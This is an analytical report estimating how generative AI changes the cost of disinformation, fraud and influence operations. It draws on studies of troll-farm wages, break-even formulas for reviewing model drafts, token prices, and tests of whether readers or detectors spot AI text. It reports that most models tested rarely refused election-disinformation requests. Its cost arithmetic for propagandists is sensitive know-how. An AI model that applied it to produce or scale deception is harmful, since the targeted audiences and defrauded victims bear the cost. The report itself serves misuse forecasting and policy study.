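# The marginal cost of a convincing fabrication in forecasts of AI misuse

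## What is the marginal cost of a convincing fabrication, and why do forecasts depend on it?

A fabrication is content made to pass for something it is not, such as an invented news story, a forged payslip, or a phone call in a cloned voice asking a grandmother for bail money. Its marginal cost is the money and labour needed to make one more, excluding setup costs. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video on request, has lowered that cost. In many forecasts of AI misuse, this fall in cost leads to more deception, which then leads to more harm.

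The message in a fabrication can be true. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, and applies the term whether or not the content is true. Staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), which ran fake social media accounts aimed at Americans, posed as Black Americans, among others. A post from such an account could be accurate in every detail and still be a fabrication, because its author was not the person in the profile.

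Marginal and fixed cost have their usual economic meanings here. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) models the marginal cost of a human-written post as the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts the writer finishes in an hour. An operator who switches to a language model may first have to train, adapt or steal it, or just teach staff to use it. Those costs are fixed because they are the same for ten posts or ten million. The marginal cost of each post is then the price of running the model once (the inference cost) plus the cost of any time someone spends checking the result.

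### Convincing to whom?

Whether a fabrication is convincing depends on its audience and how closely that audience scrutinizes it. Its convincing threshold is the quality it needs to pass that scrutiny.

People scrolling a social media feed scrutinize posts very little. Goldstein and colleagues note that if the operator only wants to distract people from another story, the quality of each message probably matters far less than it would for persuasion. But a post that easily gets past these readers can still be caught by investigators, who have identified fake accounts by a misused idiom or by a backtick where a native writer would have typed an apostrophe.

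Fraud victims are harder to generalise about. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) recounts how criminals used AI-generated participants in a video conference to obtain $25 million in transfers from the engineering firm Arup in January 2024. That fake had to convince somebody with authority over company money. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes a cruder fake, a false report of the arrest of the financial expert Martin Lewis for promoting a cryptocurrency platform. Its most likely victims were people who already trusted Lewis. Some fraudsters even seem to make their stories unconvincing on purpose. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examined a website's catalogue of scam emails and found that 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised funds and another 34% named another West African country. Herley argues that the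 sender wants most readers to recognise the story as a scam, as they do, so that only the few who might go on to pay will write back.

A bank's identity check may be fully automated. It compares a voice, face or document with the record of a specific customer, so even an excellent fake of someone else is useless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. It also lists bank transfers that criminals authorised with a victim's cloned voice or likeness. The 80% figure applies to human listeners and doesn't estimate how often a clone gets past a bank's software.

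Journalists can question the source of a fabricated article. The Inside Syria Media Center, a news site that Russian military intelligence ran as a front, placed articles by invented reporters in sympathetic publications. When the personas began to plagiarise one another, an editor who had received a submission asked about it, got an odd reply and started looking into the site. According to Goldstein and colleagues, the articles had been good enough to print, but the reporter's persona was not convincing in an email exchange.

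In court, the opposing side has a motive, and usually the time, to challenge a recording's origin as well as its appearance. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that a video of a crime could be compelling evidence even from an otherwise untrustworthy source, and they expected good forgeries to make such evidence less compelling. This also helps defendants who dismiss genuine recordings as AI-generated, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. The marginal cost of that claim is zero because the defendant doesn't have to fabricate a recording.

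The claim that AI makes convincing fakes for pennies is incomplete unless it specifies who must be convinced. Goldstein and colleagues report that people in one experiment could tell news articles by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from real ones only slightly better than chance. That result puts GPT-3 at or near the threshold for convincing participants who read an article in an experiment, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 would convince an editor who can check the story by phone.

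### Three costs that are easy to confuse

The cheapest-sounding figure is the cost per item made: one draft, one image, one minute of audio, good or bad. The cost per convincing item is higher, because it includes the drafts that the maker threw away and the time spent looking at them. Neither figure covers getting the item to anyone, or the many occasions on which it fails. For that the relevant quantity is

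cost per successful deception = (cost to make + cost to deliver) ÷ probability of success

with both costs counted per attempt.

In an invented example, a fraudster sends false invoices to companies. Each convincing invoice costs $15 to deliver, mostly for the work of finding the right recipient and getting it to them, and one in fifty results in a payment. The fraudster then starts drafting the invoices with a language model instead of by hand.

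| | Cost per draft | Share good enough to send | Cost per convincing invoice | Cost to deliver | Chance of success | Cost per successful deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $4.00 | 80% | $5.00 | $15 | 2% | $1,000 |
| With a model | $0.10 | 20% | $0.50 | $15 | 2% | $775 |
| With a model, warier clerks | $0.10 | 20% | $0.50 | $15 | 1.5% | $1,033 |

The cost per draft falls fortyfold and the cost per convincing invoice tenfold, but the cost per successful deception falls by less than a quarter. Even free invoices would only bring that last figure down to $750. If a wave of false invoices makes clerks slightly more careful, the fraudster ends up worse off. By contrast, an operation that spends almost nothing on delivery, such as one that posts in open forums, would keep nearly the whole saving. One that shows a single video to a million people would save little, because its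 production cost per viewer was already very low.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) make a calculation of this kind for political persuasion by chatbot. Persuasion is not the same as deception, but the same arithmetic applies. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot and got 55 conversations. Inference cost about five cents per conversation, and advertising brought the total to $3.68. Their survey experiments suggested that roughly one conversation in twenty would change a mind for a month or so, which gives $74 per persuaded voter. Free inference would have reduced that figure by about a dollar.

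In any figure for cost per persuaded voter, the number of voters persuaded deserves as much suspicion as the costs. With other ways of recruiting people, the chatbot's estimated cost was as low as $48 per persuaded voter, against $100 for conventional video advertising. But the $100 assumes that an advertisement works only 1% as well in the field as in a survey, the lowest guess from any of the 12 experts whom Chen and colleagues consulted, while the chatbot is assumed to keep its full effect. With the experts' median guess of 14%, the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter, which makes it cheaper than the chatbot without any change in production costs.

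Herley's scammers face a version of the same sum. The first email costs them almost nothing. Each reply, however, begins a correspondence that takes labour, and most correspondents drop out before paying. Let *C* be the cost of working on one target, *G* the net gain from a target who pays, and *d* the share of targets who would pay. Working on everybody is profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

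If one target in a hundred would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. Herley guesses that perhaps one person in 10,000, or fewer, would fall for this scam, which puts the required ratio near 10,000. The absurd email therefore earns more than a plausible one would, because the scammer avoids wasting *C* on people who will see through the story later. Such a scammer gains nothing from an AI that writes better first emails, but might gain a great deal from one that conducts the correspondence, because a lower *C* makes it affordable to talk to doubtful prospects. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) examines this possibility for a marketplace delivery-fee scam, starting from the point that an automated scammer still spends tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, on every conversation.

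### How the forecast took shape

Brundage and colleagues had already made the argument from cost explicitly in a 2018 report that covered hacking and drones as well as propaganda. The report calls an AI system efficient if, once trained, it completes a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and scalable if adding computing power or copies lets it complete many more instances of the task. Efficiency allows more actors to afford an attack, and scalability allows those who already could to attack far more often. Together, they make it worthwhile to attack targets that nobody would have bothered with before.

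The report's running example is spear phishing, in which an attacker researches a victim and tailors a message to them. It works better than generic phishing but takes skilled labour, so attackers had to choose between reaching many people and fooling a decent share of them. Brundage and colleagues expected automation to ease this trade-off unless adequate defences were developed. For forged media, they also assumed that distribution would become cheap along with production.

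Three years later there was a system to test. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes trials of GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. The model excelled at writing varied short messages on a theme with little human help. For messages aimed at particular groups, or meant to change minds, the researchers paired it with a human editor. The percentage of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people. The cost of that result therefore includes the human labour of selecting the messages. In Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), Ben Buchanan, who co-wrote the report, emphasised scale and the chance to try many variants of a message. The report held that no existing autonomous system could replace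 the whole Internet Research Agency (IRA), and it called a future of automated deception plausible without calling it inevitable.

Goldstein and colleagues set out the forecast most fully in January 2023, after a workshop with 30 experts. They sorted the likely effects under three headings borrowed from the disinformation researcher Camille François. Under *actors*, lower costs attract more propagandists, and firms that sell propaganda for hire gain an edge by automating. Under *behaviour*, campaigns grow, testing messages across platforms becomes cheaper, and new tactics such as one-to-one chatbots appear. Under *content*, messages improve, especially for propagandists who know little of the target's language or culture, and operations become harder to spot because they no longer paste the same text everywhere. Goldstein and colleagues described all these effects as possibilities. A brief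 calculation supports the claim about costs. If a person can read five posts in the time it takes to write one, a model saves money even when only a little over one in five of its outputs is usable.

Later writers tend to state it more flatly. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes a "cost collapse" that widens the pool of capable adversaries and lets them retry until an output looks right for its audience.

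### From cheaper content to harm

In simplified form, the argument is that AI lowers the cost of producing one more fabrication, so people who could not afford a campaign can now run one, and people who already ran one produce more. They use the labour they save to tailor a version to each target and to improve quality overall. Audiences therefore see more fabrications that are better made and better suited to them, and they believe or act on more of them, which increases harm. Each step depends on an assumption that the fall in cost does not itself establish.

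Cheaper content brings in new actors only if the cost of producing it was what had kept them out. Musser records that some organisations and commentators doubted this from the start, partly because disinformation was already extremely cheap to write. Goldstein and colleagues offer two cases on the other side. A researcher adapted a public model to imitate users of the message board 4chan and posted more than 30,000 of its outputs there. A Harvard medical student submitted comments by GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. In each case, one person did work that would once have taken many writers. But posting was free and open to anyone in both places, so these are about the most favourable cases one could pick for the argument that production was the constraint.

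The cost argument does not fit the Arup fraud well. With $25 million to gain, the thieves' decision would hardly have changed whether the fake video call cost $10 or $10,000. The fraud depended on whether they could get a good enough fake at all. Brundage and colleagues treat this as a new threat, separate from the expansion of old ones. It is better to keep it separate, because low cost explains the volume of attacks but very little about a rare theft with an enormous payoff.

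Forecasts of greater volume and closer tailoring assume that quality holds when nobody has time to read everything. Goldstein and colleagues noted that the models of 2022 repeated themselves, lost the thread and invented details that did not fit. Those failings have become much rarer, but the output is still hard to judge. A propagandist who writes poor Arabic gains most from a model that writes good Arabic, but is also the person least able to tell whether a given text would convince an Arabic-speaking reader. Retrying until the output is good enough still requires someone who can judge it.

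More items lead to more deception only if delivery scales too. Bengio and colleagues observe that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it, and Musser makes the same point about maintaining fake accounts and finding channels. Chen and colleagues got their cheapest conversations through a survey platform with about 110,000 active users in the United States, which would yield only some 5,500 extra votes even if every user took part. Because delivery limits these operations, CSET advised defenders in 2021 to target the fake accounts rather than the authorship of the text. The 2023 forecast does give one reason delivery might get cheaper too. If varied text keeps accounts from being caught, they last longer, and the operator saves on delivery as well as on writing.

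The trust and safety professionals in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), who deal with harmful content online, report that its quantity and the speed of its production have increased dramatically. One of their main examples is child sexual abuse imagery, which does harm without deceiving anyone, so their testimony supports the step about volume better than the steps after it.

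Last, audiences have to respond. Bengio and colleagues find limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation outside the laboratory is widespread or more effective than human manipulation, and they describe mixed results on whether tailoring a message to its reader increases its effect. The forecasts also allow for harm that hardly depends on belief. Goldstein and colleagues point out that an operation may change no one's views and still lead people to doubt credible sources, once they suspect that any given message might be fake. A clumsy fabrication that everyone sees through could contribute to that doubt as well as a convincing one could, and clumsy fabrications were cheap to produce long before generative AI.

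## How can the saving from AI be calculated?

In 2023 researchers still disagreed about whether a language model would save a propagandist any money. Musser quotes the record of a 2020 workshop on GPT-3 where some participants thought human writers might remain cheaper, while others thought automation would easily be cheaper. The output costs very little to generate, but somebody may have to read it before it is posted, and often discard it. Musser's cost model compares the labour of reviewing with the labour of writing for short social media posts, which are about the simplest thing an influence operation produces.

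### The break-even rule

If a person earns *w* an hour and writes *L* posts an hour, each post costs *w*/*L*. At $4 an hour and ten posts an hour, that is 40 cents.

In the other arrangement, a person prompts a language model, reads each draft, and either approves it (perhaps after a light edit) or discards it. Prompting and checking go α times faster than writing, so the person gets through α*L* drafts an hour, and the labour on each draft costs *w*/(α*L*). Running the model adds the inference cost, *IC*. Only a share *p* of the drafts are usable, so one usable post takes 1/*p* drafts on average:

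cost of a reviewed post = (*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*) ÷ *p*

This comes to less than *w*/*L* whenever

*p* > 1/α + (*L* × *IC*)/*w*.

The last term is the inference cost of one draft divided by the cost of one handwritten post. It was usually small even at 2023 prices. Without it, the rule is *p* > 1/α, or α > 1/*p*, which means the review speed-up has to be larger than the number of drafts it takes to find a usable one.

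Someone who can either write ten posts in an hour or check fifty drafts will therefore produce more by checking if more than ten of the fifty are usable. The wage doesn't affect the choice, because the same person earns it either way. If half the drafts are usable, an hour of checking yields 25 posts, two and a half times as many as an hour of writing. That ratio is α multiplied by *p*, and it can be compared with what people have achieved with AI in other jobs.

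A reviewer who spends more time on prompts and edits will make more drafts usable, which raises *p*, but will get through fewer of them, which lowers α. A usable rate of 75% can therefore include drafts that needed editing. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects drafts will have a lower *p* and a higher α. Musser expects each combination of model and campaign to have a best level of reviewer effort, but thinks it would be hard to predict.

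### Troll-farm wages and borrowed speed-ups

The wage figures come from journalists. *BuzzFeed News* found IRA job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 offering 40,000 roubles a month, which Musser converts to between $2.86 and $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. The range is wide because the rouble collapsed in late 2014 and because staff might have worked from 160 to 240 hours a month. In 2022 a reporter for the St Petersburg publication *Fontanka* interviewed for a job at Cyber Front Z, a group apparently linked to the IRA, and was offered the equivalent of $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. According to an earlier *BuzzFeed* article, the IRA had 600 employees and a 2014 budget of $10 million, half of it set aside for cash payments. If all the cash went on salaries, employees earned an average of $3.62 to $5.44 an hour.

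Two of these reports also give quotas. Cyber Front Z required 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. The IRA's Twitter staff had to produce only 5 to 6.25 tweets an hour.

Musser drew wages at random from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times. A handwritten post costs between 6 cents and $1.91, and 44 cents on average. That average is close to the 50 cents a post implied by "50 cent army", the popular name for China's paid commenters. The match only weakly supports the estimate, since the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts suggest that most of those commenters are salaried officials.

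The random draws also treat wages and quotas as unrelated, but they are related in the reporting. Cyber Front Z combined the lowest pay with the highest quota, so its comments cost between 6 and 14 cents each. The 2014 article's pay and quota figures for the IRA imply 58 cents to $1.09 a tweet. The 44-cent average falls between these ranges. An operation like Cyber Front Z would therefore have far less to save than the average suggests.

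There was no evidence on α from propagandists, so Musser estimated it from studies of programmers. Maxim Tabachnyk and Stoyan Nikolov reported in 2022 that Google's engineers accepted about 25% of an AI tool's code suggestions and became about 6% more efficient, which implies an α of 4.26. Eirini Kalliamvakou's study of GitHub's Copilot, published the same year, implies an α of at least 2.27 for one coding task. Kalliamvakou did not report how many suggestions the programmers rejected, but if they accepted 22% to 25%, as programmers did elsewhere, α would be between 9 and 10.5. Musser chose a range of 2 to 10 and called α one of the hardest parameters to estimate.

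Multiplying α by *p* makes these studies look less encouraging. The product was 1.06 for Google's engineers, barely above break-even, and 2.27 for Copilot's users, who got a bit more than twice as much done in the same time. Musser's best-known result combines an average α of 6 with a usable rate of 75%, so a typical reviewer produces 4.5 times as many posts as a writer. Neither coding study showed a gain that large, though posts may be easier to check than code, and language models have improved greatly since 2022.

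The range looks too cautious in another respect. Someone who writes five tweets an hour and reviews only twice as fast would spend six minutes prompting and checking each tweet. Reading a tweet takes about as long whether its author was quick or slow, so α should be highest for the operations that write most slowly, which also have the most to save.

Musser leaves *p* open and shows the results for every value from zero to one. This is sensible because *p* depends on the model, the task and how selective the operator is. The paper gives one rough indication of its value. When Goldstein, Chao and colleagues had GPT-3 write 18 propaganda articles, they judged only two irrelevant to the requested argument, which gives a usable rate of 89% by the low standard of relevance.

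### A quarter of the drafts is enough

On average, reviewing a language model's drafts becomes cheaper than writing without the model once 25% of the drafts are usable. In 95% of the random draws, this threshold lies between 12% and 51%, and nearly all of the spread comes from uncertainty about α. When the break-even rule is averaged over the same ranges, the labour of review accounts for about 20 percentage points of the threshold and inference for only four or five. So if inference had been free in 2023, the threshold would have dropped to about 20%.

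Musser's summary of the work for policymakers, CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, calls it "all but certain" that a well-run team using the models of the time would save money on content. It adds that a model with a usable rate of 50% is cheaper than human writers in almost every draw. This follows from the inputs, because Musser never lets α, the speed of checking a draft relative to writing one, fall below 2, so the usable rate needed to break even, about 1/α, can't exceed roughly 50%. If checking were only a quarter faster than writing, as it might be for an article full of claims to look up, more than 80% of the drafts would have to be usable. The conclusion is probably still right for tweets, but the reason comes from outside the simulation. Almost anyone can read a tweet in less than half the time it takes to write one.

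If 75% of a model's posts are usable, the cost of content falls by a little over two-thirds, which Musser's abstract rounds to savings of up to 70% for a highly reliable model. The saving is about 30 cents on each 44-cent post, or $3 million over ten million posts, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. The uncertainty comes mainly from wages and output.

Real operations have reached the scale of ten million posts. Musser estimates 17 million tweets each for Serbia and Saudi Arabia, 15 million for Turkey and 5 million for Russia, based on the sizes of the files that Twitter released on state-linked accounts it had removed between October 2018 and December 2021. Multiplying such totals by 30 cents would overstate the savings, because many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts were automated quotations from the Quran, which nobody paid a writer 44 cents each to produce.

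Fixed costs must also be subtracted from the savings. A campaign that needs no reviewers recovers each dollar of setup costs after about 2.3 posts. Stanford researchers fine-tuned an open model to roughly the level of GPT-3.5 for under $600, which such a campaign would recover after about 1,400 posts. A campaign with reviewers and a usable rate of 75% would need about 2,000 posts.

Training a model from scratch is another matter. Musser considers a propagandist who already has the $600 model, with a usable rate of 85%, and could reach 100% by spending $4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train. The extra 15 percentage points would pay for themselves only after about 410 million posts. King, Pan and Roberts estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million comments a year, so a customer of that size may exist. But those comments come at least partly from scattered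 officials, none of whom would recover the cost of training a model. (Musser also models what an operator loses when an AI company detects the misuse and cuts off access, which all these figures leave out.)

### One post, with and without a reviewer

In this example, the writer from before earns $4 an hour and writes ten posts in that time. The review speed-up is 5, the usable rate is 75% and the inference cost is one cent per draft, close to the middle of Musser's range.

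- By hand: $4 ÷ 10 = 40 cents a post.
- With a reviewer: the labour on each draft costs $4 ÷ (5 × 10) = 8 cents. Adding one cent for inference and dividing by 0.75 gives 12 cents a post.
- Without a reviewer: 1 cent ÷ 0.75 = about 1.3 cents per usable post.

The reviewer accounts for 10.7 of the 12 cents. If the price of inference fell by 90%, a reviewed post would still cost 10.8 cents, while the cost of an unreviewed one would fall from 1.3 cents to 0.13. Cheaper inference therefore makes little difference to an operation unless it has stopped paying people to read drafts. Goldstein and colleagues had already expected that with a public model, or one its owner reuses across enough campaigns, the cost of an output would approach the price of the electricity, which can be negligible beside the labour of writing or reviewing.

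At Cyber Front Z's rates, the saving is 6 cents a comment instead of 28. If a handwritten comment costs 10 cents, then with the same speed-up and usable rate a reviewed one costs 4 cents, a third of which is inference. When labour is cheaper, AI can save less money and the price of inference matters more.

The 1.3-cent figure assumes no reviewer, so bad drafts are posted along with the good ones. Checking a draft in this example costs 8 cents of labour and one draft in four is bad, so the operator pays 32 cents for each bad post caught. If a bad post does less than 32 cents' worth of damage to the operation, checking wastes money. If 99% of drafts were usable, catching each bad post would cost $8.

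The damage is close to nothing for a campaign meant only to bury a topic under noise, and Musser accepts that such a campaign might already have run without reviewers in 2023. An account built up over months is more valuable, and one careless post can expose it. In the spring of 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, presumably because nobody had read the output first.

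A more reliable model therefore saves money in two ways. Reviewers discard fewer drafts, which at best cuts the cost of a post from 12 cents to 9. The larger saving comes when so few drafts are bad that the operator stops reviewing them, which cuts the cost to about a cent. On Musser's figures, a model trained from scratch for $4.6 million that needed no human involvement would become cheaper than writing by hand after 10.7 million posts.

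Spot checks cost less than reviewing every draft and more than reviewing none. If the reviewer in the example reads one draft in ten, the labour cost falls to 0.8 cents a draft and a usable post costs 2.4 cents, more than half of which is for inference.

### What has happened to token prices

Musser's inference costs date from June 2023, when OpenAI charged the equivalent of $60 per million tokens for GPT-4 and Cohere, another AI company, charged $15. At those prices, a post of about 40 tokens cost between 0.06 and 0.24 cents. Musser raised the top of the range tenfold, to 2.4 cents, to allow for propagandists who run open models on their own, less efficient equipment.

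Small models now cost far less than they used to. OpenAI's 2026 price list has GPT-6 Luna at $0.50 per million output tokens, and the Chinese company DeepSeek charges $0.28 for V4-Flash. The price of the best models has fallen much less. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $40, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $10.

The table applies these prices to the worked example, at 40 tokens a draft. Keeping the usable rate at 75% certainly understates the rate for newer models, but it isolates the effect of price. Writing the same ten million posts by hand would cost $4 million.

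| Model | Price per million output tokens | Ten million usable posts, reviewed | Ten million usable posts, unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $60 | $1.10 million | $32,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $1.09 million | $21,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $1.07 million | $5,300 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $1.07 million | $270 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.28 | $1.07 million | $150 |

Between the top row and the bottom, the output price fell by a factor of more than 200, but the reviewed campaign became only about 3% cheaper.

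Forty tokens is the length of the post alone, as in Musser's estimate. A 500-token prompt would add 0.4 cents per draft with GPT-6.2 Astra, more than the cost of generating the post, and 0.005 cents with Luna. Models that reason before they answer can also use far more tokens than the answer contains. When Willison gave GPT-6.2 Astra his usual test for new models, drawing a pelican riding a bicycle, the drawing cost 12 cents at the "high" effort setting and 89 cents at the maximum. The previous Astra charged 25% more per token, but its drawing at maximum effort cost 63 cents. If a propagandist had Astra spend 5,000 tokens on every post, each draft would cost 20 cents, half the price of a handwritten post, and review labour would no longer be the main expense. With Luna, each draft would cost a quarter of a cent. The claim that the cost of inference hardly matters therefore holds for short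 posts from cheap models, but it can fail when an operator has a top model reason at length about each post.

Token prices also don't reflect how much more a token can now do. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measure the lowest cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, and find that it has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 model. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years.

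Estimates of this trend vary widely. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, the research group that published Roodman and Bye's work, found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the rate at 5- to 10-fold a year. All of these estimates rest on benchmarks. Roodman and Bye used benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, and nobody seems to have measured the price of a usable propaganda post in the same way. The token prices in the table give a slower rate of about fourfold a year, with the price per output token falling 120-fold from GPT-4 to Luna in a little over three years, although Luna is also a much better model.

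A reader signing as Mira commented under Roodman and Bye's article that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person to sign it off, and expected the price of these to fall much more slowly. The table supports this for reviewed posts. Another commenter, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall in price came from AI companies selling at a loss. The answer affects how long the trend can last, but a propagandist pays the subsidised price, like other customers.

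Progress can still make reviewed posts much cheaper if the operator uses it to improve quality. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes a model that nearly matches GPT-6 Astra on coding and professional work for a fifth of the price. An operator who could previously afford only a mediocre model for every draft can now use a good one. In the worked example, with free inference, raising the usable rate from 75% to 95% cuts the cost of a post from 10.7 cents to 8.4 cents. Doubling the review speed-up to 10 instead cuts it to 5.3 cents. Either change saves more than eliminating a one-cent inference cost.

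### Where the sums may mislead

Musser calls the model a first attempt and acknowledges its gaps. The model covers only text, and in practice only short posts. A language model might be reliable enough to save money on tweets but not on fake news articles, so the usable rate for one task can't be assumed to hold for the other. The same equations could be applied to images, but review time would then have to include a designer's touch-up work, and no one has estimated α for that.

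The equations cover only the cost of making content. They also assume that the people in charge want to save money. A government department whose budget depends on the size of its staff may not want a tool that lets it employ fewer writers.

The model assumes constant wages and the same pay for the reviewer as for the writer. The second assumption is doubtful for propagandists working in a language they write badly, who may have to pay more for a fluent speaker to judge the drafts. If the reviewer costs twice as much per hour as the writer, the usable rate has to exceed 2/α instead of 1/α for AI to save money. In the worked example, paying the reviewer $8 an hour raises the cost of a post from 12 cents to nearly 23. That is still well below 40 cents, but it removes more than a third of the saving.

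Assuming a constant cost per post is also a problem for human propagandists. They save time by pasting the same text repeatedly, so their thousandth post may cost almost nothing. Musser reasonably answers that the estimates come from monthly pay and daily quotas, and so already average over any copying. But the equations count every usable post the same, so they leave out the benefit of a language model's more varied and idiomatic text. For a team that pastes one message ten thousand times, they would show a switch to AI as an added expense, even if the varied posts kept its accounts active for months longer.

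## How has the labour changed for text, images, documents, voice and video?

Musser's cost model covers short posts, where the main labour is writing. Other fabrications used to need people with other skills, such as a forger who knew what a real passport looks like, a mimic who could imitate the boss's voice, or actors and a crew for a film. Generative AI now does most of the work of making a single item. It has helped much less with related tasks, such as finding the right victim or giving a stranger a believable history, and some kinds of fabrication need far more of this work than others.

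### Real propaganda against GPT-3

Propaganda at scale used to take a large staff, and operators working from abroad still had trouble sounding local, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025). Pasting one message into many accounts took less work, but readers who saw several copies could easily tell that the message had been copied.

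Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested how much of this writing a model could replace. They took six articles that investigators had traced to covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3 write three more on each topic. The main claim of one article was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each respondent first said whether they agreed with the main claims of four of the articles, without having read anything about them. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and said whether they agreed with those claims.

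| What respondents read | Human help given to GPT-3 | Share agreeing with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 24.4% |
| Real propaganda | | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 article | None after setup | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 article | A person removed articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 article | A person improved the prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3 article | Improved prompt, and only the best of three articles counted | 52.7% |

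Unedited GPT-3 articles came within four percentage points of those by professionals. After a person removed the two articles that missed the point, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. A better-written prompt helped about as much. Filtering takes more work as the number of articles grows, because someone has to read each one, whereas one good prompt can serve for a whole topic, so the work of writing it is closer to fixed.

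The 52.7% in the bottom row is probably too high, because the "best" article on each topic was the one that persuaded the most respondents in the same survey. An editor choosing in advance would not have that information, and the highest of three survey results is partly due to luck. The real propaganda was also not a very high standard to meet, since only 38.7% of its readers found it trustworthy and 52.4% thought it well written. Respondents were given the articles to read as part of the survey, so the experiment does not measure how hard it is to attract readers.

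### Thirty cents a month

Williams and colleagues tested later models on more of the material a disinformation campaign needs. Their DisElect dataset contains 2,200 requests for content that could be used in a disinformation operation targeting a British election, half about voting rules and half about members of Parliament (MPs). Of 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024, only three refused more than a tenth of the requests in any category.

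They then ran three experiments with 780 UK participants each. Each participant saw a mix of items, half by one model and half by people, and labelled each one human or AI. The items were account biographies, posts, replies and the openings of news stories. For nine of the 13 models, participants labelled more than half of the AI items human. Items by the best two models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, passed as human 62% and 59% of the time, more often than the human-written items shown beside them.

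The models did worst on local material. Averaged over all 13 models, items about an MP passed as human 53% of the time when the supposed author was left-wing and 48% when the author was right-wing. Items about a false change to the date of London's local elections, which only Londoners judged, passed 44% of the time. Those items also had a right-wing author, so the fair comparison is with the 48%, which is a modest gap. The human-written items also set a modest standard, because they came from another research team whose members had good general knowledge of the subject but were not professional propagandists.

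Williams and colleagues also compared costs. A Chinese content service charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten a day would cost around $4,500 a month. Generating the same volume with Gemini would cost 30 cents. This ratio of 15,000 to one compares the price a firm charges its customers with the cost of inference alone. If someone earning $4 an hour spent six minutes checking each article, the monthly bill would be about $120, still a saving of 97%. The experiments also provide little evidence about articles of that length, because participants saw only the first two sentences of each news story.

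### Can readers tell in 2026?

In *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 504 people judged short news texts, giving 2,438 ratings in total. They correctly judged whether a machine had written the text 58.4% of the time and whether the news was fake 68.1% of the time. Their accuracy on fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten texts to 60.9% over the third ten, perhaps because they were tired.

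The 58.4% figure is hard to interpret. At least 2,355 of the ratings concerned machine-written texts, so someone who answered "machine" every time would have scored about 97%. A score near 50% therefore mostly reflects how willing people were to suspect a machine, rather than random guessing. Loth and colleagues also report accuracy of 47.8% for quick answers and 56.4% for slow ones, which cannot average 58.4% unless the calculations cover different ratings.

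The companion paper has a worse version of the same problem. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,318 ratings from 1,054 people and no reliable difference between the scores they gave to human and machine texts. About 98% of the texts came from machines, which leaves roughly 46 ratings of human writing for comparison. The paper also states that each participant rated at least five texts, which should have produced more than 5,000 ratings.

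The DisElect experiments, with equal numbers of human and AI items, therefore remain the better evidence that ordinary readers do little better than guess. None of these studies tested anything newer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Writing from the models of late 2026 may be harder still to spot, but it might be easier to recognise in bulk, since several recent studies have found AI writing becoming more uniform.

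Software can recognise that style even when people can't. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models who had written each of 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-written and wrongly labelled the work of only one of 9,687 human authors as AI-written. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well for $27 per 1,000 documents. So an article that fools most of its readers can fail a check that costs less than paying the operator's own reviewer to spend a few minutes on it.

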